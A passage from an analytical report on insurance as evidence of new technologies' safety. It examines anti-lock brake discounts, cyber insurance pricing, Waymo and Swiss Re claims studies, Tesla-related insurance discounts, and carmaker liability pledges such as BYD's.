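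The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, reached a similar conclusion. It found that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In Canadian insurance data, cars with the brakes had 9% fewer claims, but the average claim cost 10% more, so the expected loss was about the same (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00). In Munich, taxi drivers randomly assigned to cars with or without the brakes had similar crash rates overall. Random assignment matters because careful drivers might otherwise have been more likely to buy the car that looked safer.

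Anti-lock brakes generally worked as designed, but some drivers felt the pedal vibrate, thought the brakes were failing and pumped them, which lengthened the stopping distance. Insurers also believed that some people drove faster because they trusted the brakes. A track test with a trained driver would have missed both problems.

In late 1995, almost two years after the insurers' own institute published its study, USAA told customers it was ending the discount because its claims showed virtually no difference. During those two years, a forecaster who relied on the discount would have been worse informed than one who followed the news. The discount may have been a marketing decision from the start, and some executives at brake manufacturers suspected that insurers ended it only to cut costs. The same doubt applies to the discount an insurer offered for Tesla's Autopilot in 2017.

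Anti-lock brakes had a different result on motorcycles than on cars. The same insurers' institute estimated that they cut motorcycle collision claims by 20% and fatal crashes by 31% (IIHS, 2013). It asked regulators to require them on all new road motorcycles.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer system failures. It is the closest of these cases to AI insurance, because the technology changed quickly, insurers had little claims data, and one piece of malicious software could harm thousands of customers at once.

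*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined how insurers set their prices, using 235 filings made with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. Only 56 explained how the insurer had arrived at its prices. Many of those insurers admitted that they had no reliable data, and some copied competitors or relied on their underwriters' judgement. One wrote that it could not use claim counts because "we have not experienced any claims over the past three years".

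Other insurers used figures from unrelated types of insurance. One estimated how cyber losses would grow from ten years of claims under fiduciary liability policies, which cover people who mismanage money such as pension funds. It chose these policies because they had similar limits and it expected claims to develop in a similar way. A change in fiduciary claims could therefore have changed its cyber price even if the cyber risk had stayed the same.

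The filings included 69 distinct rate schedules, the tables and formulas that produce a premium. Nineteen used flat rates that did not depend on the customer's security. In slides on the same study, Romanosky and colleagues show how one insurer calculated a flat rate for computer attacks. The insurer multiplied a 0.20% chance of a claim by an average cost of $49,800 to get an expected loss of $99.60. It then set the premium at $153, so that 35% of it would cover profit and other loadings. This is the standard actuarial formula, but many insurers took the frequency and cost from industry surveys and academic reports.

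The other 50 schedules started from a base rate, usually set by the customer's size, and multiplied it by a series of factors. Of these, 39 also used answers to questions about security. In one example from the slides, an insurer asked whether a customer had a written security policy and whether it reviewed the policy every year. Answering yes to both multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and answering no to both multiplied it by 1.10 to 1.20, so the worst answers could make the premium 50% higher than the best. Romanosky (2022) later said that insurers did not know which security measures reduce risk most, so a low premium could reflect a customer's paperwork more than its security.

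Insurers that guess separately can arrive at very different prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, studied rate schedules from 26 insurers in California and found base premiums for cyber liability between about $1,200 and $21,100. They tried to extract a collective estimate from these prices, just as the average guess at a county fair can come close to the weight of an ox. For each insurer, they chose a possible distribution of losses, calculated the expected payout at each deductible and limit, and adjusted the distribution until the results matched the insurer's filed prices as closely as possible.

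Woods and colleagues used 6,828 insurance prices to estimate that a retailer with $50 million in revenue had a 2.3% chance per year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. They treated the whole premium as expected loss, but premiums also cover expenses and profit, so the estimate is too high if the insurers' expectations were right. If expenses and profit made up 35% of each premium, the figure would be about 1.5%. Averaging prices across insurers could cancel some of their independent mistakes, but it would not remove mistakes they copied from each other.

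Woods and colleagues also found three insurers that had changed the price of the same policy over time. One cut its price sharply in 2018, another cut its price by more than 40% after nine years, and the third raised its price slightly. Prices seemed to fall as more insurers entered the market, although the policies differed in what they covered.

These cuts came at about the time of the largest cyber loss insurers had yet faced. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American drugmaker Merck claimed under property policies that did not clearly include or exclude cyberattacks. Insurers call this silent cyber. Most exposure to AI agents was silent in the same way in early 2026. Estimates of the insured loss from NotPetya later passed $3 billion, largely because of Merck's silent cover. Merck's insurers argued that a war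 exclusion applied because Western governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, but a New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023.

Because so much of the loss fell on property policies, it had little effect on the price of dedicated cyber insurance. Cyber premiums held relatively steady between 2017 and 2018, according to a US Government Accountability Office study reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Property premiums were no better a signal of cyber risk, since insurers had never calculated a price for that risk. In 2020, Lloyd's of London began requiring its insurers to state in each policy whether they covered cyber losses, starting with property policies.

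Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, finally changed the price of cyber cover. Claims for customers' own losses under dedicated cyber policies rose from 1,000 in 2015 to almost 9,000 in 2020, according to figures from the broker Howden in ITPro's *Cyber insurance premiums increased by a third in the last 12 months* (2021). Some of that growth came from new customers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the share of clients buying cyber cover at another large broker rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. That share less than doubled, so new customers probably explain only a small part of the nearly ninefold increase in claims.

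Insurers paid out 47 cents in claims per dollar of cyber premium in 2019 and 73 cents in 2020, according to an estimate from the rating agency Fitch cited in Marketplace's *As ransomware and other cyberattacks grow, cyber insurance struggles to keep up* (2021). To get back to 47 cents with the same claims, they would have had to raise prices by 55%. Howden recorded a 32% rise in the year to June 2021, which would have brought the figure down only to 55 cents, and expected increases to continue, possibly into 2022. Insurers also dropped customers they considered too risky and reduced cover. Some policies with a $1 million limit would pay only $250,000 if a fraudster tricked an employee into transferring money.

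Cyber insurers raised their premiums in response to past losses. Anyone following published reports of ransomware attacks would have known about the problem before premiums rose.

Global cyber insurance rates have since fallen for 13 consecutive quarters, including a 4% drop in the third quarter of 2026, when American rates were flat, according to an index by the broker Marsh (Hemenway, 2026, *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*). Dyson (2026) attributes the decline to competition between insurers. In the UK, companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion received the largest reductions, at 19%.

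Cyber insurance rates fell 13% in 2025, but recent claims do not clearly show that companies have become safer from hackers. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) cites figures from the insurer Chubb showing that, among large American businesses, the average claim more than doubled to over $4.4 million in 2025 while the number of claims fell 34%. Multiplying the two changes gives an increase of more than 32% in expected loss. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) also reports rising loss ratios in the United States.

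Prices may be falling simply because insurers charged too much in 2021. Marsh's Serena France-Hayhurst told Dyson that prices were still above pre-2019 levels and that insurers considered them sufficient. The cyberattack that stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in 2025 did not push prices up, partly because some of that year's high-profile victims had little or no cyber insurance. An insurer's claims record leaves out uninsured failures, however serious.

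### Which signals came early

| Signal | Date | Later evidence | Lead or lag | Right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford covers boilers it has inspected | From 1866 | Inspection lowered loss ratios, by the industry's own account | Lead: inspectors found defects before explosions | Probably right |
| Pools offer only $60 million of nuclear liability cover | 1957 | No US incident has exceeded the primary layer | No measurable lead | Too cautious about the accidents that happened; unsettled for the worst ones |
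| Satellite launch rates fall to 7% | 1998 | Losses of $1.64 per dollar of premium in 1998–99 | Lag: rates rose after the losses | Wrong |
| Falcon 9 launch rate falls to 3.1% | 2016–2019 | One failure in more than 300 later launches | Lag: followed the public flight record | Right |
| USAA discounts anti-lock brakes | Until 1995 | Claims studies found no saving | Lag: ended almost two years after the 1994 study | Wrong |
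| State Farm gives no voluntary discount | By 1995 | The same claims studies | Possible lead, if the policy predates 1994 | Right |
| Cyber prices steady, with some cuts | 2017–2018 | Payouts rose from 47 to 73 cents per dollar by 2020 | Lag: insurers reacted to ransomware claims | Wrong |
| Cyber prices rise | 2020–2022 | Prices later fell as competition returned | Lag: followed the rise in claims | Right about the direction; perhaps too high |
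| Cyber prices fall | 2023–2026 | Average claims are rising for large US firms | Unclear | Too early to tell |

Hartford is the clearest case of an insurer that knew something before the public did. It knew because its employees had looked inside the boilers, whereas most of the other insurers relied on past losses or each other's prices.

The table can't show how often insurers are right about new technologies. Anti-lock brake discounts attracted attention because insurers withdrew them, and cyber pricing did when ransomware made it look mistaken. Products that insurers priced correctly from the start are less likely to be written about. The record can also favor insurers that succeeded. Hartford survived long enough for its owner to publish an admiring history, while records of a boiler insurer that inspected badly and went bankrupt in 1870 would be much harder to find.

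Even a random sample of five technologies would reveal little about how accurately insurers price new risks. If insurers had been right about two of the five, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. Researchers could run a fairer test with the regulatory filings that Romanosky and colleagues used. They would take every new type of cover that insurers filed in a given year and compare the expected loss behind each price with the claims that followed, including for products that insurers stopped selling.

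## Insurance claims and premiums for automated cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has published its insurance claims but not its premiums. Insurers have advertised their prices for Tesla's driver-assistance systems without disclosing how many claims arose while those systems were driving. Readers cannot check those prices against Waymo's claims, because Waymo's cars are Level 4 and carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's systems are Level 2 and need the driver's constant attention.

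Claims record past losses, but they can mislead a forecaster through bad luck, late reporting or a poor comparison with human drivers. Insurers set premiums by predicting future claims, so a premium can also be wrong because the insurer misread the risk or charged less to attract new customers.

### The two Waymo claims studies

In 2022 Waymo began working with Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compares their third-party liability claims, which are requests for compensation from people who hold the car responsible for an injury or damage. Over 3.8 million miles with no human at the wheel, Waymo had no bodily injury claims and three property damage claims, or 0.78 per million miles. Human drivers in Swiss Re's data had 1.11 injury claims and 3.26 property claims per million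 miles. At those rates, they would have had about 4 injury claims and 12 property claims over the same distance.

The human baseline came from more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private driving, according to Waymo, and the researchers adjusted it for mileage and postcode. Because the baseline is so large, nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo claims. Di Lillo and colleagues also found lower claim rates than the human baseline in more than 35 million miles of test driving. A trained specialist sat behind the wheel on those trips, so these rates reflect the combined performance of the automated system and its supervisor.

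The second study covered 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Both injury claims were still open. Its human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

Robotaxis are fairly new cars, but their modern safety equipment explains very little of the difference in claims. The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021 that had features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than all drivers.

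The next table gives a range for the true average behind each count, to account for chance. The lower end is the average at which a count at least as high as Waymo's would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the average at which a count at least as low would be equally rare.

| Study and type of claim | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | 95% range for Waymo's true average | Implied reduction |
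|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, injury | 0 | 4.2 | 0 to 3.7 | 13% to 100% |
| First, property | 3 | 12.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 29% to 95% |
| Second, injury | 2 | 26 | 0.2 to 7.2 | 72% to 99% |
| Second, property | 9 | 78 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 78% to 95% |

There were no injury claims in the 3.8 million miles covered by the first study, and Waymo announced that its cars had "completely eliminated" them. The data were also consistent with a reduction of only 13%. The absence of claims was unremarkable, because at the injury claim rate in the second study, a fleet would have a 74% chance of driving that far without one.

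The second study is far stronger evidence. If the fleet had the human injury rate, the chance of two or fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles would be about two in a billion. But the study can't show whether Waymo's cars had improved since the first study. Property claims fell from 0.78 to 0.36 per million miles, but with so few claims, a difference that large would arise about 15% to 20% of the time even if the true rate had stayed the same.

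### Who counted the claims, and what they left out

Three of the first study's authors worked for Swiss Re and three for Waymo, according to the record of the version published in *Heliyon* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024). Swiss Re has reason to want accurate figures because it sells cover for such risks, but it also hopes to do business with robotaxi companies. Waymo chose to release the results. A company with a poor claims record could have kept its data private, so published claims data probably come from the safer operators.

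Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the study, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay some claims for reasons other than responsibility. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Waymo might pay a small, doubtful claim to avoid bad publicity. But its cars also record their surroundings, and the recordings could defeat a claim that a human driver without a camera would have had to pay. That would reduce the number of claims without reducing crashes.

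The postcode adjustment may also be imperfect, because car insurers usually locate a risk by where the driver lives, while a robotaxi's risk depends on where it drives. Late claims are a smaller problem for the main result. One more injury claim would raise Waymo's count from two to three, still far below 26.

### Enough claims to prove a lower rate, too few to set a price

An insurer has to decide how much to charge per mile, so it needs to know more than whether Waymo causes fewer claims than human drivers. Suppose, using invented figures, that an average injury claim costs $100,000 and an average property claim $10,000. The second study's human baseline would then imply an expected loss of 13.4 cents a mile, and Waymo's 11 claims would imply 1.1 cents.

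If claims against Waymo cost about the same as claims against human drivers, the insurer can be confident that Waymo's expected loss is below the human figure. But the estimate of 1.1 cents is uncertain, because the 95% range for injury claims alone runs from 0.1 to 2.9 cents a mile. If the insurer charged 1.5 cents a mile to cover claims, it might make a large profit or pay out about twice what it had collected.

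If a court awarded $5 million for one of the two open injury claims, that award alone would cost 19.8 cents for every mile in the study, more than the assumed cost of human driving. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that lower injury rates may not curb robotaxi liability losses in American courts. "Nuclear verdicts" are exceptionally large jury awards. Juries may be less forgiving of a rich technology company than of an ordinary driver. If so, a high premium for robotaxis would be weak evidence of how often they crash.

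Insurers also have to set rates for particular cities and software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) studies 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. The data are crash reports rather than insurance claims, and they include minor crashes and crashes that other drivers caused. The reported crashes were about 13 times as frequent per mile as the claims in the second Swiss Re study.

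| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The weights come from an extension of Bühlmann's credibility formula. Even in Phoenix, where the cars had driven nearly 47 million miles, the city's own record gets less than half the weight. An insurer that used the blended figure would charge the Phoenix fleet for 51% more crashes than it had. The weight on a city's own record would probably be lower still for liability claims, which are much rarer.

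Austin's crash rate was probably lower than the high figure in the table. For most of the period, Jang had only Waymo's total mileage, and divided it between cities according to their shares of all the miles driven up to December 2025. Austin's service is newer than the other three, so its share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of all miles.

The estimates are almost too imprecise to use for a city where Waymo has not yet driven. Jang compared Miami, Boston and Denver with four cities where Waymo has driven, using their roads, population and fatal crashes. The 95% range for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold difference. One million miles of local driving would change the central estimate greatly, to 0.3 if there were no crashes or 2.1 if there were three.

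The central estimates for the new cities are also suspiciously low, at 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, compared with an average of 5.6 in the four existing cities. The forecasts appear to leave out the effect of the most common software version, which has about six times the baseline crash rate in Jang's model. An insurer should treat the wide ranges as a sign of real uncertainty but should not rely on the central estimates.

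Software updates make old data less useful, as they do for AI agents. The crashes in Jang's data involved three versions of Waymo's system in less than a year, and nearly all the evidence concerned one version. An insurer pricing the newest version would have to rely mostly on crashes involving its predecessor.

### Crash reports since the claims studies

By February 2026 Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles, about eight times the distance in the second claims study. If its claim rates had stayed the same, it would have had about 71 property claims and 16 injury claims. The top of the 95% range for the injury rate would then be about 3 times the bottom, instead of 30 times. That would be much more useful for setting premiums. The newer public evidence comes from crash reports rather than insurance claims.

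In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published a study of driverless Waymo cars, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Jergler, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. They had 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% range for the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%.

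A 68% reduction in crashes is compatible with an 88% reduction in property claims. Crash reports include cases where another driver runs into a Waymo, for example from behind at a red light, but liability claims mostly don't.

The IIHS results varied a lot between cities, so the overall figure may not hold in a new one. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, though IIHS attributed the Austin figure to a small sample. In September 2026, Waymo itself reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

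The first claims study appeared almost three years before the IIHS study, so claims data correctly indicated early on that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. The claims study preceded Waymo's own crash statistics by much less time. Jang cites a 2024 study by Kusano and colleagues, based on 7.1 million Waymo miles, that found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers had.

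Claims data could be more informative about Waymo's competitors than about Waymo. American rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. An insurer that covers another fleet would normally know the fleet's claims and mileage. If outsiders could see that fleet's premium, a change in it might therefore give them information that no public database contains.

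### Root's discount for Autopilot

The best-known early discount for automated driving was based on a public statistic that proved unsound. In May 2016 a driver in Florida died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, closed its investigation in January 2017. Its report compared the rate of crashes that set off the airbags before and after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. The rate fell by almost 40%, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

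Two months later Root, a start-up insurer in Ohio, offered a discount to Tesla owners with Autopilot. Korosec (2017) explains in *Tesla's Autopilot Has Caused One Insurer To Slash Rates* that the programme grew out of NHTSA's investigation. Root's phone app recorded a test drive of two or three weeks, and the discount increased with the share of suitable motorway miles the customer drove using Autosteer.

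NHTSA's figure could not justify a discount of that kind. The agency had compared periods before and after Autosteer was installed, without checking whether drivers had it switched on. In 2018 the agency called the comparison cursory and said it had not assessed whether Autosteer was effective.

Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm, sued to obtain the underlying data and published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* in 2019. The data lacked mileage for many of the cars around the time Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA had treated those miles as if nobody had driven them, which makes a crash rate look too high. If 13 crashes occurred over 16 million miles but 6 million of those miles are missing, the rate appears to be 1.3 per million miles instead of about 0.8. An error of that size in the pre-installation rate would be enough to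 create the whole 40% fall.

Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars had complete mileage records. Their crash rate rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Tesla objected that the firm had discarded most of the data. The remaining cars may well have been unusual, so the result does not show that Autosteer caused crashes, only that the data could not support the claim of a 40% fall.

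Root based its discount on NHTSA's number, so the discount was not independent evidence. Root also risked very little, because it sold insurance only in Ohio and a customer needed an iPhone as well as a Model S or Model X with Autopilot. The publicity may have been worth more to a start-up than the discounts cost, even if Autosteer prevented no crashes.

### Lemonade's price for Full Self-Driving

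In January 2026, Lemonade, an American insurer that sells home, pet and car cover, cut its rate by about 50% for each mile a Tesla drives with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced driver-assistance system than the 2017 Autopilot. The offer began in Arizona on 26 January and in Oregon a month later, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla's Data* (2026). Lemonade extended it to Colorado in June, as Recamara (2026) reports in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*.

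Unlike Root, Lemonade uses private data. With Tesla's cooperation, Lemonade's models use information from the car's computer to identify whether the person or the software was driving. Lemonade told Bloomberg Law that the lower rate reflects "what the data shows to be significantly reduced risk" (*Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use*, 2026), but it has not published that data.

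Even if FSD miles do produce half as many claims, the software may not be the reason. Suppose cars have 2 claims per million miles on motorways and 6 in cities, whether FSD or a person is driving. If customers do 80% of their FSD miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles, they will average 2.8 claims per million FSD miles and 4.8 per million manual miles. FSD miles would then be 42% cheaper to insure, even though FSD prevented no crashes. Lemonade could make money from a discount on that basis, but a forecaster would learn nothing from it about FSD's reliability. Lemonade may adjust for the type of road, which a forecaster could check in its rate filings with state regulators.

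The price also reflects the combined safety of the driver and FSD, since some FSD miles end safely after the driver takes over in time. To price those miles properly, Lemonade has to decide how to classify a crash that happens a few seconds after a takeover. If it counts such crashes as human driving, FSD will look safer than it is.

Customers save less than the headline discount. For someone who pays $40 a month plus 5 cents a mile and drives 1,000 miles a month, half of them using FSD, the bill would fall from $90 to $77.50, or about 14%. An insurer could afford a cut that modest to attract Tesla owners, so it could partly be marketing.

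Lemonade's dependence on Tesla for data is another reason for caution. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) describes a Reuters investigation that concluded Tesla's published FSD safety statistics are highly exaggerated. It also reports that the Dutch regulator approved FSD but refused to explain how it had judged the system safe, citing Tesla's commercial secrets. Raw readings from individual cars are harder to exaggerate than a published average, and Lemonade can compare them with the claims it receives. But if Lemonade based its January price mainly on Tesla's data, its judgement was only partly independent of Tesla's.

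Lemonade would need time to learn from its own claims whether a 50% discount is the right size. Suppose about 1,000 customers each drive 10,000 miles on FSD in a year, for a total of 10 million miles. At 3 claims per million miles, human driving would produce 30 claims over that distance. If Lemonade had 15, the 95% range for the reduction in claims would be 18% to 72%. Lemonade would know that FSD miles were cheaper to insure, but a 50% discount could still be far too large or too small.

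Lemonade's published results don't show how its FSD policies are performing either. Cueto (2026), in *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money*, reports that the company's premiums grew 34% to $1.55 billion and that its gross loss ratio was rising. Those figures combine insurance for pets, homes and every kind of car, so a good or bad year for FSD policies might not show up in them.

A later price change should be more informative than the launch price. Lemonade said in January that it expected to cut rates further as Tesla updated the software. In October, PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) still put the discount at about 50%. If Lemonade cuts the rate within weeks of an update, it will have few claims from the new version and must be relying on Tesla's data or its own expectations. A cut after a full year of claims would be better evidence,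 provided Lemonade's ordinary car rates had not fallen too.

### Tesla's own insurer and earlier driver assistance

Tesla also sells car insurance, and it has better data on its cars than any other insurer. According to S&P Global Market Intelligence, Tesla's insurance business had a loss ratio of roughly 103% in 2024, compared with about 66% for American car insurers generally. This means Tesla paid out more in claims than it earned in premiums, before counting its expenses.

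Tesla's high loss ratio is a poor result for an insurer but weak evidence that its cars are unsafe. If Tesla charged 30% less than its rivals would have charged the same customers, its loss ratio at their prices would have been about 72%. Expensive repairs would also raise the ratio without any extra crashes, and the figure covers all driving by Tesla's customers, including miles driven with the software switched off. The ratio is clearer evidence about pricing. Tesla's premiums may be too low despite its excellent data, because it earns money when cheap insurance helps to sell a car.

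The Highway Loss Data Institute, the claims-data affiliate of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, can use claims from many insurers to compare cars of the same model with and without a feature. In 2024 the two institutes published studies of partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars. They found benefits from crash-prevention features such as automatic braking, but no convincing evidence that partial automation further reduced crashes or claims.

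These results don't directly contradict Lemonade's discount. The Nissan and BMW systems were older and less capable than FSD. The institutes also compared cars by their equipment, without knowing when drivers had it switched on. If a system halves claims while in use but drivers use it for only 10% of their miles, total claims fall by 5%, which a study could easily miss. Lemonade avoids this problem by recording each mile separately, but it then has to account for FSD being used on different roads from those people drive themselves.

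Other insurers have not accepted that the evidence justifies a separate price. In July 2026 NAMIC, the trade association for American mutual insurers, responded to the IIHS study by asking for "credible claims data". *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that insurers want data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before they price automated driving differently from human driving.

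Higher repair costs could cancel out a safety improvement. If an automated car crashes half as often but its sensors double the average cost of a claim, the expected loss stays the same, much as it did for anti-lock brakes in Canada. NAMIC's members also have a commercial reason to ask for data, since they compete with an insurer that gets it directly from Tesla. Their reluctance is a sign that they lack evidence and should not be taken as a judgment that automated cars are dangerous.

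### Compulsory cover and Allianz's policies for Waymo

The most visible insurance figures for driverless cars are legal minimums. According to PYMNTS, 38 American states have rules on liability cover for these cars, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Legislators chose these amounts, so they are not evidence of how often the cars fail.

A minimum insurance requirement can still make an insurer's refusal informative. If a company had to buy $5 million of cover and every insurer turned it down, it could not operate, and outsiders might notice the delay. An approved application is weaker evidence, because the insurer may have charged a very high price. Where a state accepts a bond or proof of the company's own funds instead, an insurer may never have examined the cars.

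In September 2026 Waymo announced a partnership with Allianz Partners, part of the German insurer Allianz, for its planned European service. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that the partnership covers insurance, claims handling, safety research and vehicle recovery, starting in Germany. The insurance includes fleet, general liability and product liability cover. PYMNTS reports that Allianz will supply fleet and product liability cover for launches in London and Munich.

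Allianz's decision adds a little to the evidence on Waymo, since a large insurer is putting its name and presumably some of its money behind the cars. But the decision came after both Swiss Re studies and the IIHS study, so Allianz could have reached a favourable view from public evidence alone. The announcement did not include the premium, the limit or the share of each loss Waymo will pay itself. If Waymo pays the first few million dollars of every claim, Allianz could make money even if the cars crash far more often in Munich than in Phoenix.

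## Carmakers and AI developers that promise to pay

Allianz agreed to insure Waymo after most of the safety evidence was public. A carmaker could promise to pay for its own system's crashes before such evidence is public, because it sees the driving logs first. But the promise may cost it very little, depending on which crashes qualify, who pays first and who decides the cause.

### Volvo and Mercedes

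In a speech in Washington in October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. He also urged American regulators to agree on national rules for self-driving cars. Volvo was then preparing a trial with families in Gothenburg, which it later scaled back. By the end of 2025 it had still not sold private owners a car that could drive itself unsupervised, so for ten years the promise covered no customer driving, and a carmaker with terrible software could have made it too.

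Mercedes accepts liability for collisions under Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, in defined conditions, according to EVXL's *BYD Pays for Crashes Its Driver-Assist Causes* (2026). Those conditions were narrow in the United States. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reports that the system worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, by day, in good weather and where lane markings were readable. Customers paid $2,500 a year for it.

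Mercedes could have afforded this promise with a mediocre system. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each drove 1,000 miles a year with Drive Pilot on. At the illustrative expected loss for human drivers used earlier, 13.4 cents a mile, their claims would cost $134,000 a year, while their subscriptions would bring in $2.5 million. Even if the system's expected losses per mile were five times a human driver's, claims would use only 27% of the subscription revenue. Crashes in slow motorway traffic are also usually cheaper than average. The pledge is therefore evidence that Drive Pilot was not dangerous in traffic jams, but it is almost no evidence of how the system would have performed elsewhere.

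### BYD's two pledges

BYD, the world's largest maker of electric cars, has gone further than either company. On 9 July 2025 it promised to cover losses for users of its God's Eye driving system in China while the car parks itself, Yicai Global (2025) reported. newmobility.news' *In China BYD lets your car park itself* lists repairs, damage to other people's property and compensation for injuries as covered whenever the BYD is legally at fault because of a malfunction or an error in the parking software. Owners deal with BYD's after-sales service instead of their insurer, so their premiums do not rise, according to InsideEVs' translation of the company's statement.

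The decision seems to have drawn on private data. According to Deep News' *BYD's Intelligent Parking Accident Probability Less Than One in a Million* (2025), Li Yunfei, BYD's head of branding and public relations, described the meeting at a fan event five weeks later. Some staff wanted to cover only cars that had received a large software update. The engineers then presented data putting the chance of a parking accident below one in a million, and the chairman, Wang Chuanfu, decided to cover every existing car at once. If the story is true, measured reliability changed the terms of the pledge, as a forecaster would hope. But the story comes from BYD's publicity chief, and the report does not say whether the figure is per parking attempt.

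At that rate, if a car parks itself once a day and each accident costs an assumed 5,000 yuan, the pledge would cost BYD less than 2 yuan per car per year. If the pledge were worth even 100 yuan per car per year in extra sales and goodwill, BYD would break even at about 55 accidents per million parkings. The pledge therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than the engineers' figure does.

City driving is a harder test. On 28 May 2026 BYD (2026) promised to pay for accidents that happen while a driver is using its city navigation function "in compliance with regulations" and for which the car is legally liable. The function steers, changes lanes and handles traffic lights, but is only a Level 2 system. In electrive's *BYD introduces damage cover for driver assistance system in China*, Wang describes the pledge as accepting liability at Level 2 that is mandatory only at Levels 3 and 4.

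BYD's cover lasts one year and has no upper limit. *比亚迪免费、无上限兜底智驾高阶功能风险* (2026), from the insurance trade outlet 慧保天下, gives the detailed rules. The cover applies whoever is driving the car, but excludes commercial vehicles. Buyers qualify if they purchase a car with the A or B version of God's Eye before 28 May 2027, and existing owners qualify by installing version 5.0 of the software. After an accident, the owner must report it to the traffic police and obtain their finding on fault. BYD's technical department then decides whether the accident qualifies for payment from BYD, without outside supervision or a published standard.

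BYD's payouts depend largely on how the department reads one condition. BYD's announcement refers to accidents that happen *while* the function is in use, but a later summary of the terms, in 快科技's *比亚迪解释什么才是真兜底* (2026), refers to accidents *caused by* assisted driving. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, so BYD could blame an inattentive driver for almost any crash. It would still pay for most of these crashes under the announcement's wording, but could refuse a large share under the summary's wording.

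Chinese rules make drivers legally responsible for crashes, so BYD is volunteering to pay losses that would otherwise fall mainly on drivers and their insurers. Drivers keep their legal responsibility under this pledge. TechRepublic's *BYD Offers Crash Cost Coverage for God's Eye Assisted Driving* points out that paying these costs is different from accepting legal responsibility for every crash.

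Other carmakers' pledges can cover much less than the advertised maximum suggests. Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (2026) describes one owner's policy, under which any accident costing less than 10,000 yuan went first to the owner's own insurer, and the assisted-driving cover then paid 500 yuan. The carmakers XPeng and Avatr also require the owner's insurance to pay first, although Avatr advertises cover of up to 6 million yuan.

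| Pledge | Driving covered | Length | Limit | Does the owner's insurance pay first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD, July 2025 | Automated parking | Life of the car, by one account | None | No |
| BYD, May 2026 | City navigation | One year | None | No |
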